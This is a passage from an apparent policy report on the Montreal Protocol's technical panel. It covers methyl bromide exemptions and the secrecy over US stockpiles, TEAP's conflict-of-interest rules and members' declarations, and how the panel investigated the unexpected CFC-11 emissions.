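The new timetable built in several chances to supply the missing evidence:

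| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 24 | Governments submit nominations |
| March 7 | The committee's co-chairs send initial findings and questions |
| March 28 | Governments reply |
| April | The committee meets and proposes recommendations |
| Mid-May | The secretariat publishes TEAP's report |
| July | Governments can meet the committee |
| Early August | Governments send more information or appeal |
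| Late August | The committee reassesses incomplete or contested nominations |
| Early October | The Parties receive the final report |

The committee could also recommend only part of a request. In its report on the 2024 round, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024) explained that the committee had done this when feasible alternatives existed, or when a government had not shown that there were none for part of the nominated use. Sometimes the committee accepted that growers needed time to switch and recommended an amount to cover the transition.

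To calculate a lower amount, the committee used default assumptions, which it called standard presumptions, about things like how much methyl bromide a grower needs per hectare. Plastic films that hold the gas in the soil allow a smaller dose to be as effective, so a grower who asked for the old dose had to explain why. These defaults are useful because the committee can apply them without private data from the applicant.

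But decision XVI/4 also imposed requirements on the committee. When it proposed a cut, it had to cite its evidence and indicate where the alternative was feasible in similar circumstances. If it treated two countries differently for the same use, it had to explain why. The Parties had to approve its presumptions every year, and it had to set them aside where a government demonstrated that local circumstances were different. If regulators had not approved an alternative for sale, the committee was to recommend the exemption unless growers had another feasible option.

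Most of this is reasonable, since a government whose farmers are about to lose a chemical is entitled to reasons, and citations let others check them. But together, the rules required the committee to gather a good deal of evidence before it could act on an applicant's failure to provide any. This added considerable work, and the Parties acknowledged a "heavy workload" in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/5*. They also asked members to declare their interests, but left the form of the declaration for later.

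### Companies kept their stocks secret

None of these methods helped much with the condition on existing stocks. American chemical suppliers had built up large stocks of methyl bromide before the phase-out. EPA had collected figures on these stocks since 2003, but the companies claimed the figures were confidential business information, and the agency refused to publish even a national total.

EPA relied on the figures. In 2004 it required companies to report their holdings so that, as its notice explained, it could work out how much new production the country needed. Other governments had to vote on that production without knowing the total held. EPA wrote in its 2007 rule that the nominations showed how each use met every condition in decision IX/6 except the one on stocks. TEAP had a mandate to review that condition.

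Unlike the halon committee in 1993, the methyl bromide committee had no estimate of existing stocks in the country requesting the largest exemptions.

NRDC sued for the figures in August 2004. It wanted only the total, and said that EPA would not have to reveal where anyone stored the gas. It already knew from an EPA letter to Congress and another agency document that companies held at least 22 million pounds, or about 10,000 tonnes. Chemical companies sued to stop EPA from releasing the total.

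The companies eventually dropped their suits, and on September 7, 2006, EPA (2006) published year-end totals for about 35 companies. It had also decided that these totals did not qualify for confidential treatment. By then the Parties had settled the American exemptions for 2005, 2006 and 2007. EPA's *Other Regulatory Information* later extended the series to 2007, so one can compare what companies held at the start of each year with the whole amount the Parties approved for critical uses:

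| Year | US stocks at the start of the year | Approved for US critical uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12,994 t | about 9,600 t |
| 2006 | 9,974 t | about 8,200 t |
| 2007 | 7,671 t | 6,749 t |
| 2008 | 6,458 t | about 5,400 t |

In each of these years, companies already held more methyl bromide than all the critical users were supposed to need. The gap was even wider when the Parties met in Montreal in March 2004, as companies had held 16,422 tonnes at the end of 2003. The Parties expected 1,283 tonnes to come from stocks in 2005, about a tenth of what companies held at the start of that year.

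In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide*, David Doniger of NRDC said that secrecy had kept other countries from insisting that Americans use their stocks first. Drusilla Hufford, who ran EPA's ozone programme, replied that growers needed a "cushion" in case production stopped. Only one company, Chemtura, still made methyl bromide in the United States. Some of the stock went abroad, to developing countries and critical users elsewhere.

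Both had a point. If critical users had met all their needs from stocks in 2005, about 3,400 tonnes would have remained for exports, emergencies and other users, and new production would have had to resume in 2006. The stocks could therefore have replaced roughly one year of production, leaving almost no reserve. This would have fallen far short of making the exemptions unnecessary, but it was much more than the Parties asked for, and they could not weigh the choice properly without the stock figure.

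NRDC also tried to enforce the condition in court. It argued that EPA had broken the Parties' decisions by allowing the maximum amount of new production without subtracting the stocks, and by letting growers without exemptions buy from those stocks. The appeals court rejected the case in August 2006. Judge Randolph wrote that decisions of the Parties are not law that American courts can enforce, and the court refused to reconsider in February 2007, according to Wiley Rein (2007), the law firm that represented the methyl bromide suppliers.

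Publishing the totals had less immediate effect than either side might have expected. Governments first had them in New Delhi in the autumn of 2006, when they decided the exemptions for 2008. They approved 21% of the baseline against a request for 23%, about the same proportion of the request as the year before. For 2007, EPA cut new production to 16.9% of the baseline, below the 20.2% the Parties had allowed, and made critical users rely more on stocks than the Parties required. But it had proposed that option in July 2006, two months before it released the totals.

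The committee might have been able to force the issue earlier, because its rules from November 2004 allowed it to class the American nominations as "unable to assess" until the government supplied a national total. This would have been a modest request, since a competitor could learn very little about any one company from a total across 35. But it would have penalized growers, while the suppliers who wanted secrecy would have owned a scarcer product. The committee had also just watched governments deadlock over the same nominations, so it had reason to hesitate.

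### Exemptions fell almost to nothing

Governments submitted more than 140 nominations for 2005, totalling 18,700 tonnes. The total fell every year until 2014, rose for a year when the phase-out reached developing countries, and then fell again. By 2016 the only American exemptions were for California strawberries and dry-cured pork, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. For 2025, TEAP received one nomination, from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island.

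The Parties approved it, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* notes Canada's commitment not to ask again for 2026. The farming site Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) that Canada's pesticide regulator has since cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting.

This decline counts against the critics' worst fear, that the exemptions would undo the phase-out. It does not resolve NRDC's economic objection that exemptions rewarded growers who delayed and penalised those who had spent money on alternatives. American growers gave up more than nine-tenths of their exempted use between 2005 and 2013. Perhaps the alternatives only became good enough during those years, helped by research on which the US government had spent over $150 million since 1994. Or perhaps many growers could have switched sooner and had no reason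 to. The totals fit either explanation, and telling them apart would require yields and costs from comparable farms with and without methyl bromide.

The delay did cause harm. An expert for NRDC estimated that the new production allowed for 2005 would eventually cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. The UN's ozone scientists calculated in 2006 that if the exemptions stayed at that year's level indefinitely, the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would be 4.7% higher than if the exemptions ended in 2010. The actual effect was smaller because governments kept cutting the exemptions.

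Exemptions also didn't cover all use, because American growers without one could legally buy gas made or imported before 2005. The Los Angeles Times put these purchases at about 2.5 million pounds (1,100 tonnes) in 2005, while NRDC's *Bush Admin. Refuses to Stop Production or "Black Market" in Methyl Bromide* put them at up to 6 million pounds. EPA defended the practice, saying some growers used old stock while they tried alternatives, and so never applied for an exemption.

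TEAP warned in 2024 that a fall in exemptions is not in itself evidence that growers have adopted alternatives, since they may be using up old stocks. TEAP still cannot check this, because only governments that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks. It thinks about 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide may be unreported worldwide, some of it in cylinders that could leak, and has again suggested that every Party report its stocks.

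## The ozone technology panel's rules on conflicts of interest

When the Parties rewrote the methyl bromide committee's working methods in 2004, they asked its members to declare their interests but didn't specify how. In November 2012, they set rules for doing so across all of TEAP in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. Members still agreed to follow it in declarations they signed in January 2026.

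The engineers who know most about a refrigerant often work for a company that sells it. The Parties decided to keep such people on the committees, make them declare their interests every year, and exclude them only from particular pieces of work.

### Why the Parties tightened the rules in 2012

The Parties approved a code of conduct for TEAP in 1996, according to a survey of such rules by the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2010). TEAP had also drafted guidelines on recusal, but in 2011 the Parties told it to revise them, taking account of other organisations' rules, and not to apply them until the Parties had approved them (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXIII/10*).

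The IPCC was TEAP's main example. It had decided to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and sent governments a first draft in February 2011 (IPCC, 2011). TEAP drew on the IPCC's guidelines when it revised its own, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 July 2012* (2012), an account of the talks in Bangkok. Canada, Australia and Switzerland stressed that recusal rules were important, and the United States introduced a draft decision. India and China were more concerned that too few experts came from developing countries, which then supplied about a third of them.

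The final decision mentions the IPCC's new conflict committee and a similar procedure under the treaty on persistent organic pollutants, but no misconduct by any TEAP member. The Parties wrote that they wanted to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict and to keep the public's confidence. They seem to have been catching up with other panels rather than responding to a scandal, although the fight over methyl bromide had already shown how much money could depend on a committee's judgement.

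### What counts as a conflict

Under the decision, an interest is a conflict of interest if a reasonable person would judge that it significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. The interests of a member's partner and dependants count too.

This test leaves the judgement to a reasonable outsider rather than the member. The Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC Members* page carries the refrigeration committee's declarations. In one of them, a technical adviser to the Indian company Blue Star declares small shareholdings in Blue Star and another company, and adds that they have no influence on decisions. He may well be right, but his own opinion doesn't count under the definition.

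Members agree in writing to follow the rules. Once a year they disclose any potential conflict and say who pays for their participation, and they have 30 days to report a material change. The decision gives examples of what to disclose:

- patents and other ownership of a substance, technology or process that TEAP will consider
- shares or bonds in an organisation with an interest in the work, but not holdings through a general mutual fund
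- jobs, consultancies and directorships in such an organisation, paid or unpaid
- advice to a government on significant questions about carrying out the treaty, or work on its negotiating positions
- paid research and grants related to a controlled substance or an alternative to it

The first three extend to a member's partner and dependants.

A member who has to disclose an interest does not necessarily have a conflict. An employee of a refrigerant maker reports the job every year and keeps the seat, unless the job fails the reasonable-person test for a particular piece of work. The Parties left themselves a good deal of discretion. They also wrote that members should not be in a situation that could lead a reasonable person to discount their work. A strict reading would exclude anyone whose employer sells the products under review, but the Parties cannot have meant that, because many committee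 members work for such companies.

TEAP's rules cover only current interests. A pending job application counts, but the chance that a member might apply for a job some day does not. An interest stops counting once it has ended and can no longer reasonably affect the member's assessment. One member of the refrigeration committee, a former vice-president at the air-conditioner maker Carrier, had to declare his shares in the company and his part-time consulting for it, but the old job alone would probably not have counted. Someone who left a chemical company last month and kept no financial tie to it could fairly argue that no conflict exists. Other bodies look further back. The UNFCCC survey describes a list, used elsewhere in the UN system, that covers commercial posts held in the previous four years.

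Under paragraph 12 of the guidelines, a member's strong opinion or particular perspective "does not create a conflict of interest". An engineer who has argued for years that propane is too dangerous for air conditioners can therefore help assess propane, although owning a patent on a competing refrigerant may prevent them from doing so.

UNEP's *Draft decision on the terms of reference, code of conduct and disclosure* (2012), which came out of the Bangkok talks, includes alternative wording that governments considered, under which a strong opinion did not necessarily create a conflict "but it may do so". That wording would have given each side in a technical dispute a way to remove the other side's experts, because almost anyone who has worked on a subject for 20 years has opinions about it. The Parties also dropped a sentence that described the relevant interests as "ordinarily financial",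 so a non-financial interest can still create a conflict.

To deal with bias from members' opinions, the Parties expect the committees to balance different perspectives and affiliations as far as possible. This matters because an engineer who has spent a career on fluorinated gases may prefer them without being paid to, and no recusal rule would cover that. The panel of the early 1990s, for example, faced the complaint that it favoured HCFCs and HFCs.

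The remedy is to put someone who knows the alternatives on the same committee. The decision provides no vote or appeal against an unbalanced committee. But at least once a year TEAP must publish a table of the expertise it has and the expertise it needs, and each task force must explain how TEAP chose its members.

### Members who withhold a business secret must leave the discussion

Some interests are hard to declare without giving something away. Suppose an engineer is advising a company on a refrigerant that the company has not announced. If she names the client and describes the work, competitors will learn about the project. Paragraph 10 lets her leave it out. A member may decline to disclose information if disclosure would do material harm to any of these:

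- defence, national security or imminent public safety
- a current or prospective court case
- the ability to assign future intellectual property rights
- the confidentiality of commercial, government or industrial information

Under paragraph 11, a panel member who withholds information must say that she is doing so, and her colleagues must exclude her completely from discussions and decisions on related topics. A researcher at an AI company with an unreleased model would face the same choice between disclosure and exclusion. The July 2012 draft listed two more possible grounds for withholding information, international relations and personal confidentiality, but the Parties removed both.

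A member who admits a conflict can sometimes stay for the discussion, so complete exclusion is harsher and gives members a reason to disclose. It also means the committee doesn't have to weigh an interest it knows nothing about.

Only the member who withholds information knows which topics are related to it. In the standard declaration form, the member therefore promises to make sure they are excluded from those topics. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the member's honesty.

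Paragraph 10 covers members' own activities, interests and funding. It doesn't require anyone to hand over test results, costs or stock figures, so it would not have helped the methyl bromide committee find out how much gas American suppliers held. An engineer who discloses her employer but doesn't mention a failed trial has complied with the disclosure rules, though perhaps not with her duty under the code of conduct to act in good faith. The 2012 rules therefore do little about the kind of withholding that Parson described in the early panels.

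The rules offer some protection to a company that shares what it knows. Members may not knowingly benefit from non-public information they obtain through their work for TEAP, and only members and people they designate can see the drafts and background material. But a competitor's engineer may be in the same meetings, and she can't forget what she hears there.

### How TEAP recuses a member

If someone raises a possible conflict, the decision sets out several steps:

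1. The co-chairs consult the member and try to settle the matter. They can bring in the government that nominated the member, and an advisory body.
2. If the talks stall, TEAP can ask the head of the Ozone Secretariat to choose an outside mediator.
3. If that fails too, colleagues decide. The co-chairs of a technical options committee can recuse one of its ordinary members, who may appeal to TEAP. To recuse one of TEAP's own members, who include the co-chairs of all the committees, three-fourths of TEAP must agree. The same majority applies on appeal. The member concerned has no vote.

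TEAP has 18 to 22 members, so 17 to 21 would vote on a colleague's recusal. It would need 13 to 16 votes, depending on the panel's size, and five or six members could block it. Oddly, dismissing a member altogether takes one vote fewer, because it requires only a two-thirds majority, although a dismissed member can appeal to the Parties.

The high threshold for requiring recusal helps protect dissenters. A simple majority could use recusal to silence one, such as the only hydrocarbon specialist among people who work with fluorinated gases. But the high threshold also means that a few loyal colleagues can block the recusal of a member with a real conflict.

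A recusal covers a defined area of work. TEAP can exclude the member from both the discussion and the decision, exclude them from the decision only, or choose some other arrangement. The members write their reports by consensus, so even a member excluded only from the decision can no longer block a text.

Recused members may still answer questions at the committee's request. This rule suits a panel that depends on company experts, because the person with the conflict is often the one who knows how the product behaves. A committee comparing two refrigerants could ask an engineer from one refrigerant's manufacturer about its operating pressures, then choose between the two after she leaves. Her answers could still be selective, so the committee needs someone else who knows enough to ask the right questions. It is less clear whether members excluded for withholding information may also answer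 questions, because the decision defines recusal as non-participation due to a conflict.

The advisory body consists of the two co-chairs of the Open-ended Working Group, in which governments prepare the Parties' decisions, and the president of the Bureau of the Meeting of the Parties. At the Bangkok talks, for instance, the co-chairs came from Jordan and the Netherlands. The body meets only when someone needs advice and has no extra money for travel.

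The July 2012 draft described a more independent body of three people with expertise in ethics, none of whom had ever served on TEAP or its committees. The Parties instead chose their own officers, who cost nothing and already hold their positions. But these officers are government delegates, and their countries may have a stake in the report that the member is helping to write. The body only advises, which limits the damage any bias could do.

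The advisory body must keep the information it receives and the advice it gives confidential, and the decision does not require TEAP to publish its recusals. The secretariat posts members' declarations online, but these list only interests, not what anyone did about them. An outsider could see that an engineer holds shares in Carrier, but not whether he left the room when the committee discussed Carrier's products.

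### Who sits on the refrigeration committee

The refrigeration committee is a good test of the rules because its members assess products that many of their employers sell. It also has about twice as many members as the Parties' norm of roughly 20. The count below uses the Ozone Secretariat page as of November 21, 2026. It includes the four co-chairs and 38 members but not the two consulting experts, and it sorts people by the affiliation next to their name, even where their declaration describes other work.

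| Listed affiliation | Co-chairs and members |
|---|---|
| Makers of refrigerants, equipment or vehicles | 15 |
| Consultants, including consulting and testing firms | 10 |
| Universities | 9 |
| Research institutes | 2 |
| Industry bodies | 2 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 2 |
| Intergovernmental organisation | 1 |
| Government agency | 1 |
| **Total** | **42** |

Manufacturers are the largest group, with 15 members from 12 companies, but not a majority. Carrier, Daikin and Trane have two members each. Another member develops refrigerants for Chemours, which DuPont created from its chemicals business in 2015. DuPont was the largest CFC maker, and the organisers denied seats to producers in 1989. None of the four co-chairs works for a manufacturer.

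Seven people declared a financial interest. Three of them own all or part of a consulting or testing firm, and the other four hold shares in companies that make refrigerants or cooling equipment. An eighth person, a Carrier employee, listed his Carrier shares under "other interests" instead. Three people declared a proprietary interest in something TEAP might consider. Nobody withheld information under paragraph 10.

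The affiliations in the table understate the links to industry. They make three people with such links look like outsiders. One of the consultants has long-term contracts with Danfoss, Daikin and Chemours, which all have employees on the committee, and owns about $55,000 of Danfoss shares. A professor in Guangzhou advises Chinese manufacturers of air conditioners. Two industry associations reimburse the travel expenses of one co-chair, an independent consultant.

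But the members do not all have the same interests. A product manager at Johnson Controls promotes natural refrigerants, which include ammonia and hydrocarbons. The professor in Guangzhou has government funding to study the safety of propane, and the head of Japan's industry association has worked on air conditioners and water heaters that run on carbon dioxide. Anyone proposing a forecast like TEAP's in 1991, which gave propane no role, would now have to convince several members who know the alternatives well.

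The page lists 18 of the committee's 42 members under developing countries, which is close to the Parties' goal of about half. But seven of the 18 live in Europe or North America, so the committee may know less about servicing air conditioners in developing countries than you would expect from the list.

### Members write their own declarations

The decision does not give anyone the job of checking what members declare, and the refrigeration committee's forms show the result:

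- Three company employees wrote "None" under employment, although they had described their jobs a few lines earlier.
- The Chemours employee declared a proprietary interest because her employer develops refrigerants. An employee of Orbia, another maker of fluorinated chemicals, declared none.
- The Chemours employee's entry for who funds her participation is blank.
- A declaration by a Carrier employee had expired on December 31, 2025, and was still on the page almost 11 months later.
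- One consultant described his work only as "I am an engineer" and answered the question about advice to governments with "Yes".

These gaps look like careless form-filling rather than concealment. In most cases the missing fact appears elsewhere on the same form or is obvious from the employer's name. But the gaps show that members understand the questions differently, so counting the answers to one question can be misleading. A secretariat official could fix most of this in an afternoon. Publishing the forms also helps, because a competitor or campaign group can read them and object.

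Even a complete declaration of interests leaves open where a member's loyalty lies. Members serve in a personal capacity and accept no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. Yet nine of the 15 people from manufacturers said that their company paid at least part of the cost of their participation. An employer can influence these members without instructing them, because they already know which findings it would welcome.

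Some of this money fills a gap left by the treaty's trust fund. In 2012 Andersen, then a co-chair of TEAP, told governments that the fund supported travel by experts from developing countries, while experts from richer countries depended on governments, companies and associations, and he warned of the consequences of inadequate funding. If the Parties banned company money without replacing it, they would lose some of the experts they most need.

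Company employees can also lead committees. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* page lists a co-chair of the fire suppression committee who is a full-time employee of Collins Aerospace. The company makes fire-suppression systems for aircraft and pays for his participation. He is an obvious choice because he has studied halons and their replacements for over 35 years, but his employer's business also makes him a clear case for the reasonable-person test.

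### Governments nominate the experts, and the meetings are closed

Government employees can serve on TEAP and its committees, but current representatives of the Parties cannot. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* page, one of TEAP's three co-chairs works full time for EPA, the agency that put together the American requests for methyl bromide. She declared in February 2025 that she does not help develop significant American positions for the treaty's meetings, but that EPA has an interest in the treaty because the agency carries out the national rules. Another EPA employee, who serves on the refrigeration committee, declared in January 2026 that he does not work for any organisation with an interest in the committee's subject, which contradicts her statement about EPA.

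Governments also nominate and appoint the members of TEAP itself. The co-chairs appoint the members of the technical options committees, but only after full consultation with the government concerned. So a government that expects to ask for exemptions can put forward experts likely to be sympathetic, and can discourage the nomination of a critic.

The Parties have tried to make the selection of panel members more open. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, they have asked governments to consult TEAP's table of missing expertise before nominating anyone, and governments can now see each other's nomination forms. An interest shared by governments would be harder to deal with, because the Parties both choose the panel and use its advice.

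TEAP is not allowed to recommend policy, which limits what a biased member can achieve. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because when a committee finds that a use has no feasible alternative, an exemption usually follows and a supplier can go on selling the chemical.

Observers cannot attend the meetings of TEAP or its committees. Outsiders can submit information, and members can invite them to present it in person. Closed meetings probably make company experts more willing to admit that a product has failed, and they protect members from pressure by their own governments. But outsiders cannot tell whether a member with a conflict of interest steered the discussion.

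The main check on this is that reports must reflect minority views, as the halon experts' report did in 1989. TEAP must also pass on a committee's report unchanged, except for editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. If TEAP disagrees with the report, it must say so in separate comments. Both rules help only if some member disagrees and is willing to say so in front of people who may be customers, suppliers or future employers.

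## The unexpected CFC-11 emissions of 2018 and how fast the panel answered

Governments tell the Ozone Secretariat how much of each controlled substance their companies make. They had reported close to zero production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the ban on making it became worldwide in 2010. In May 2018, scientists reported that somebody was probably still making it in large quantities.

Nobody knew who was making the CFC-11, so TEAP couldn't send them questions, as the methyl bromide committee could with governments that wanted exemptions. TEAP had to work out what the producers were doing from air measurements and its members' knowledge of the industry. It gave governments a preliminary answer about six months after they asked, and a final one four months later.

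### Air samples contradicted the production reports

Manufacturers had used CFC-11 mainly in aerosols, insulating foam and the cooling systems of large buildings. It escapes slowly from old foam, so emissions continue for decades after production stops, but they should shrink as the stock runs down. In 2018 the gas still supplied a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere.

NOAA measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas's concentration fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Earlier assessments had projected that the decline would speed up.

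A slower decline does not prove that emissions have risen. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so a change in the winds that carry it there can have the same effect. Two other observations pointed to new emissions:

- The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%. Most emissions occur in the north and take time to spread south, so a wider gap suggests a growing northern source.
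- At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began after 2012 to rise and fall together with other industrial gases. In autumn, much of that pollution comes from eastern Asia.

Montzka's team used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, to about 25% above the 2002–2012 average. More detailed simulations suggested that unusual winds could account for up to half of this increase, but no simulation with constant emissions after 2012 reproduced the wider gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres. Old foam would have had to start leaking much faster to explain the rise, which the team thought improbable. It concluded that the likely cause was unreported new production.

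### Ten months from the request to the final report

At their annual meeting in November 2018, the Parties adopted decision XXX/3, in which they asked TEAP where the emissions might be coming from and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel to summarize the atmospheric evidence.

| Date | Step | Months after publication |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | *Nature* publishes the paper | 0 |
| November 2018 | The Parties adopt decision XXX/3 | 6 |
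| March 2019 | Governments' information is due, and the task force meets in Vienna | 10 |
| May 2019 | TEAP publishes its preliminary report | 12 |
| July 2019 | Governments discuss the report in Bangkok and send more information | 14 |
| September 2019 | TEAP publishes its final report | 16 |
| November 2019 | The Parties meet again | 18 |

*Nature* received the paper in November 2017 and published it six months later. Governments then waited another six months, until their annual meeting, to ask for a report, and the task force took six more to produce a preliminary one.

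Only China had sent information in time for the preliminary report, according to the final report, TEAP (2019). In July the task force gave governments a list of ten kinds of information it still lacked, such as the capacities of chemical plants, the fate of old stockpiles and proof that companies had dismantled their CFC plants. China, the European Union, Japan, Mexico, Russia and the United States then supplied details, which the task force used to correct its assumptions. Without the preliminary report, governments would have had a much vaguer idea of what to send.

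In the final report, the task force also highlighted new text and struck through deleted text. It had argued in the preliminary version that large suppliers of foam chemicals would not risk their reputations by knowingly using CFC-11. It deleted this argument and cited Volkswagen and Enron as companies that had taken such risks.

### How the task force worked without access to the producers

The task force had 22 members and eight consulting experts. Most already served on TEAP or its committees. Others worked for Carrier, NRDC, the foam-chemicals supplier Huntsman, and the fluorochemical makers SRF and Mexichem. The consulting experts included Montzka and Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol, who was tracing the emissions to their source. Two members came from China.

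A company that sells legal chemicals loses business to an illegal competitor, so the industry members had a reason to help expose one. They also knew how someone could adapt a plant to make CFC-11 and which customers might buy it.

The task force first had to find out whether old products could explain the rise. It built a model of the "bank", the CFC-11 that companies had made but that had not yet escaped:

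1. Start with all reported production since the 1930s, and add estimates for producers that did not report, such as those in Russia.
2. Divide each year's production among rigid foam, cooling equipment and uses that release the gas quickly, such as aerosols.
3. Apply a leakage rate to each stage, from the chemical plant to the landfill.
4. Add up the leaks for each year and compare the total with the emissions that scientists had calculated from air measurements.

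With the settings the task force thought most likely, the model roughly matched the air measurements until 2012. After that, it predicted falling emissions, while the measured ones rose. The task force then added hypothetical new production to the model until its results matched the measurements, which took 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year.

This is several times the 13,000-tonne rise in emissions because rigid foam traps most of the gas. For every 1,000 tonnes that escape while factories make this foam, at least 3,000 tonnes stay inside it. New production also had to offset the expected decline in leaks from old products.

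The task force tried many other explanations, including some extreme ones:

| Explanation | Could it match the measured emissions? | Task force's view |
|---|---|---|
| Old products leak 50% faster or slower than assumed | No | No known practice would release enough |
| Leakage from old foam triples, to 24% a year | Yes | No known practice would cause it |
| New CFC-11 goes into cooling equipment | No | Commercially unlikely |
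| New CFC-11 goes into flexible foam, as in cushions | Yes | Commercially unlikely |
| Someone releases new CFC-11 straight into the air | Yes | Commercially unlikely |
| New CFC-11 goes into rigid foam | Yes | Likely |

Several explanations fitted the measurements, so the model could not settle the question. Knowledge of the trade did more to narrow them down. Makers of flexible foam had little reason to switch to CFC-11, which someone had offered for sale at $2.20 a kilogram, when they could buy another chemical, dichloromethane, for $0.35–0.70.

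Makers of rigid foam had a reason to go back to CFC-11. Many used HCFC-141b, which became scarcer and more expensive once its phase-out began in 2013, and they could do so with only slight changes to their recipes. TEAP's foams committee had obtained a copy of the $2.20 offer and had seen others online. Campaigners and journalists had also been investigating foam makers in China since mid-2018.

The case against old foam as the source of the emissions was strong but still depended on assumptions. For north-eastern Asia, the task force deliberately chose figures that would make leaks from foam as large as possible. It assumed that the region's factories had put 280,000 tonnes of CFC-11 into rigid foam, which is more than 55% of all the CFC-11 that developing countries had reported making since 1986, excluding what chemical plants used up as a raw material. Even with these figures, the task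 force concluded that the region's old foam could not account for the emissions measured from eastern China.

But the task force's modelled estimates for a related gas, CFC-12, were consistently lower than the emissions calculated from air measurements. The task force took this as a sign that its assumptions were highly uncertain and called the CFC-12 results inconclusive. The range of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes is therefore less precise than it looks.

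The task force also compared 22 ways of making CFC-11 and thought two most likely. One used very small plants with minimal equipment, which would make CFC-11 that was impure but good enough for foam. The other used large existing plants built for legal refrigerants. Small plants alone seemed unlikely to produce 50,000 tonnes a year. After governments sent more information, the task force decided that using large HCFC-22 plants was also unlikely, because inspectors monitor them. It kept the method on the "most likely" list anyway because it was technically feasible, so it is unclear what the ranking means.

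Both methods need carbon tetrachloride, and the task force estimated that the illegal producers would have used 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes of it a year. China had enough spare capacity to make that much, and the European Union may have had enough too. The figures therefore showed that large-scale production was possible, but not where it took place.

### Where the emissions came from, and how they fell

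*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019), published in the same month as the preliminary report, traced much of the rise to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The study combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer modelling of the winds to estimate where polluted air had been and how much gas it had picked up there. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise.

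The stations' measurements could trace the emissions to a province but not to a factory. In its press release, *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the University of Bristol said the study could not determine which industry was responsible. TEAP could not locate the emissions, but its analysis of who would want CFC-11 helped to identify the industry.

By 2019 emissions had fallen back. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these figures, in tonnes a year:

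| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Scientists know the changes in CFC-11 emissions better than the totals, because much of the uncertainty comes from how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere, which affects every year's figure in a similar way. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, plus or minus 6,000. Eastern China contributed about 60% of the global decline since 2014–2017, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

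The 2021 paper attributes the decline mainly to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. Chinese officials told the treaty's meetings that inspectors had found banned substances, but far less than the air measurements implied. Arrests, seizures and demolitions followed, according to the science news service idw.

The panel can take only limited credit for the decline. Emissions in eastern China of two chemicals linked to CFC-11 production suggest that production there was already falling during 2017 and 2018, before TEAP had reported anything and perhaps before the first paper came out. The publicity in 2018 may have sped up the decline. TEAP contributed by making it much harder for any government to blame the emissions on old buildings and refrigerators, and by warning that the new foam would keep leaking CFC-11.

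### What let TEAP answer within a year

The task force was able to start with evidence that no producer could withhold. CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a factory that hides its output from inspectors still raises the concentration over Hawaii. NOAA and a separate research network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, together measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites, and both detected that its decline had slowed and later sped up again. Outsiders have no comparable way to observe what happens inside a frontier AI developer.

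TEAP also had people ready who knew the treaty and one another and had conflict-of-interest rules to follow, so nobody had to negotiate a new institution before the task force could begin. In September 2019, TEAP also delivered its final report on that year's methyl bromide requests and another on energy-efficient cooling.

The annual meeting gave the experts a mandate and a deadline. TEAP's normal cycle runs from one meeting to the next:

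1. The Parties make a request at their meeting, usually in November.
2. TEAP forms a task force over the winter.
3. The task force reports in about May.
4. Governments discuss the report at a working-group meeting in the middle of the year.
5. TEAP revises the report if necessary, and the Parties decide what to do at their next meeting.

The CFC-11 investigation kept to this timetable even though it was a response to a surprise. An IPBES assessment takes about three years.

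A recent request began the same way. At their November 2025 meeting, the Parties asked TEAP, in decision XXXVII/6, to help with refilling the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to meet the treaty's limits. Most of the task force members listed by the Ozone Secretariat signed their declarations of interest in January 2026, about two months later. Marco Gonzalez and Bella Maranion, one of the co-chairs, had both served on the CFC-11 task force. On the normal cycle, the new task force's report would be due in the spring of 2026, in time for a decision that November.

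If evidence appears just after a November meeting, though, the Parties may have to wait almost a year to commission a study of it, unless they call an extraordinary meeting as they did over methyl bromide.

The three panels still publish full assessments of ozone science, environmental effects and technical options every four years. The scientific panel reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions in its 2018 assessment but could not identify the country responsible. In Decision XXX/3, the Parties asked that panel for a supplement, with the final version due at their 2020 meeting, a year after TEAP's final report was due.

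The slow assessments helped the fast investigation because they contained projections of how CFC-11 should decline if everyone obeyed the ban. Without such a baseline, a gas that was still declining would have attracted little attention.

### Five years unnoticed, and gaps in the network

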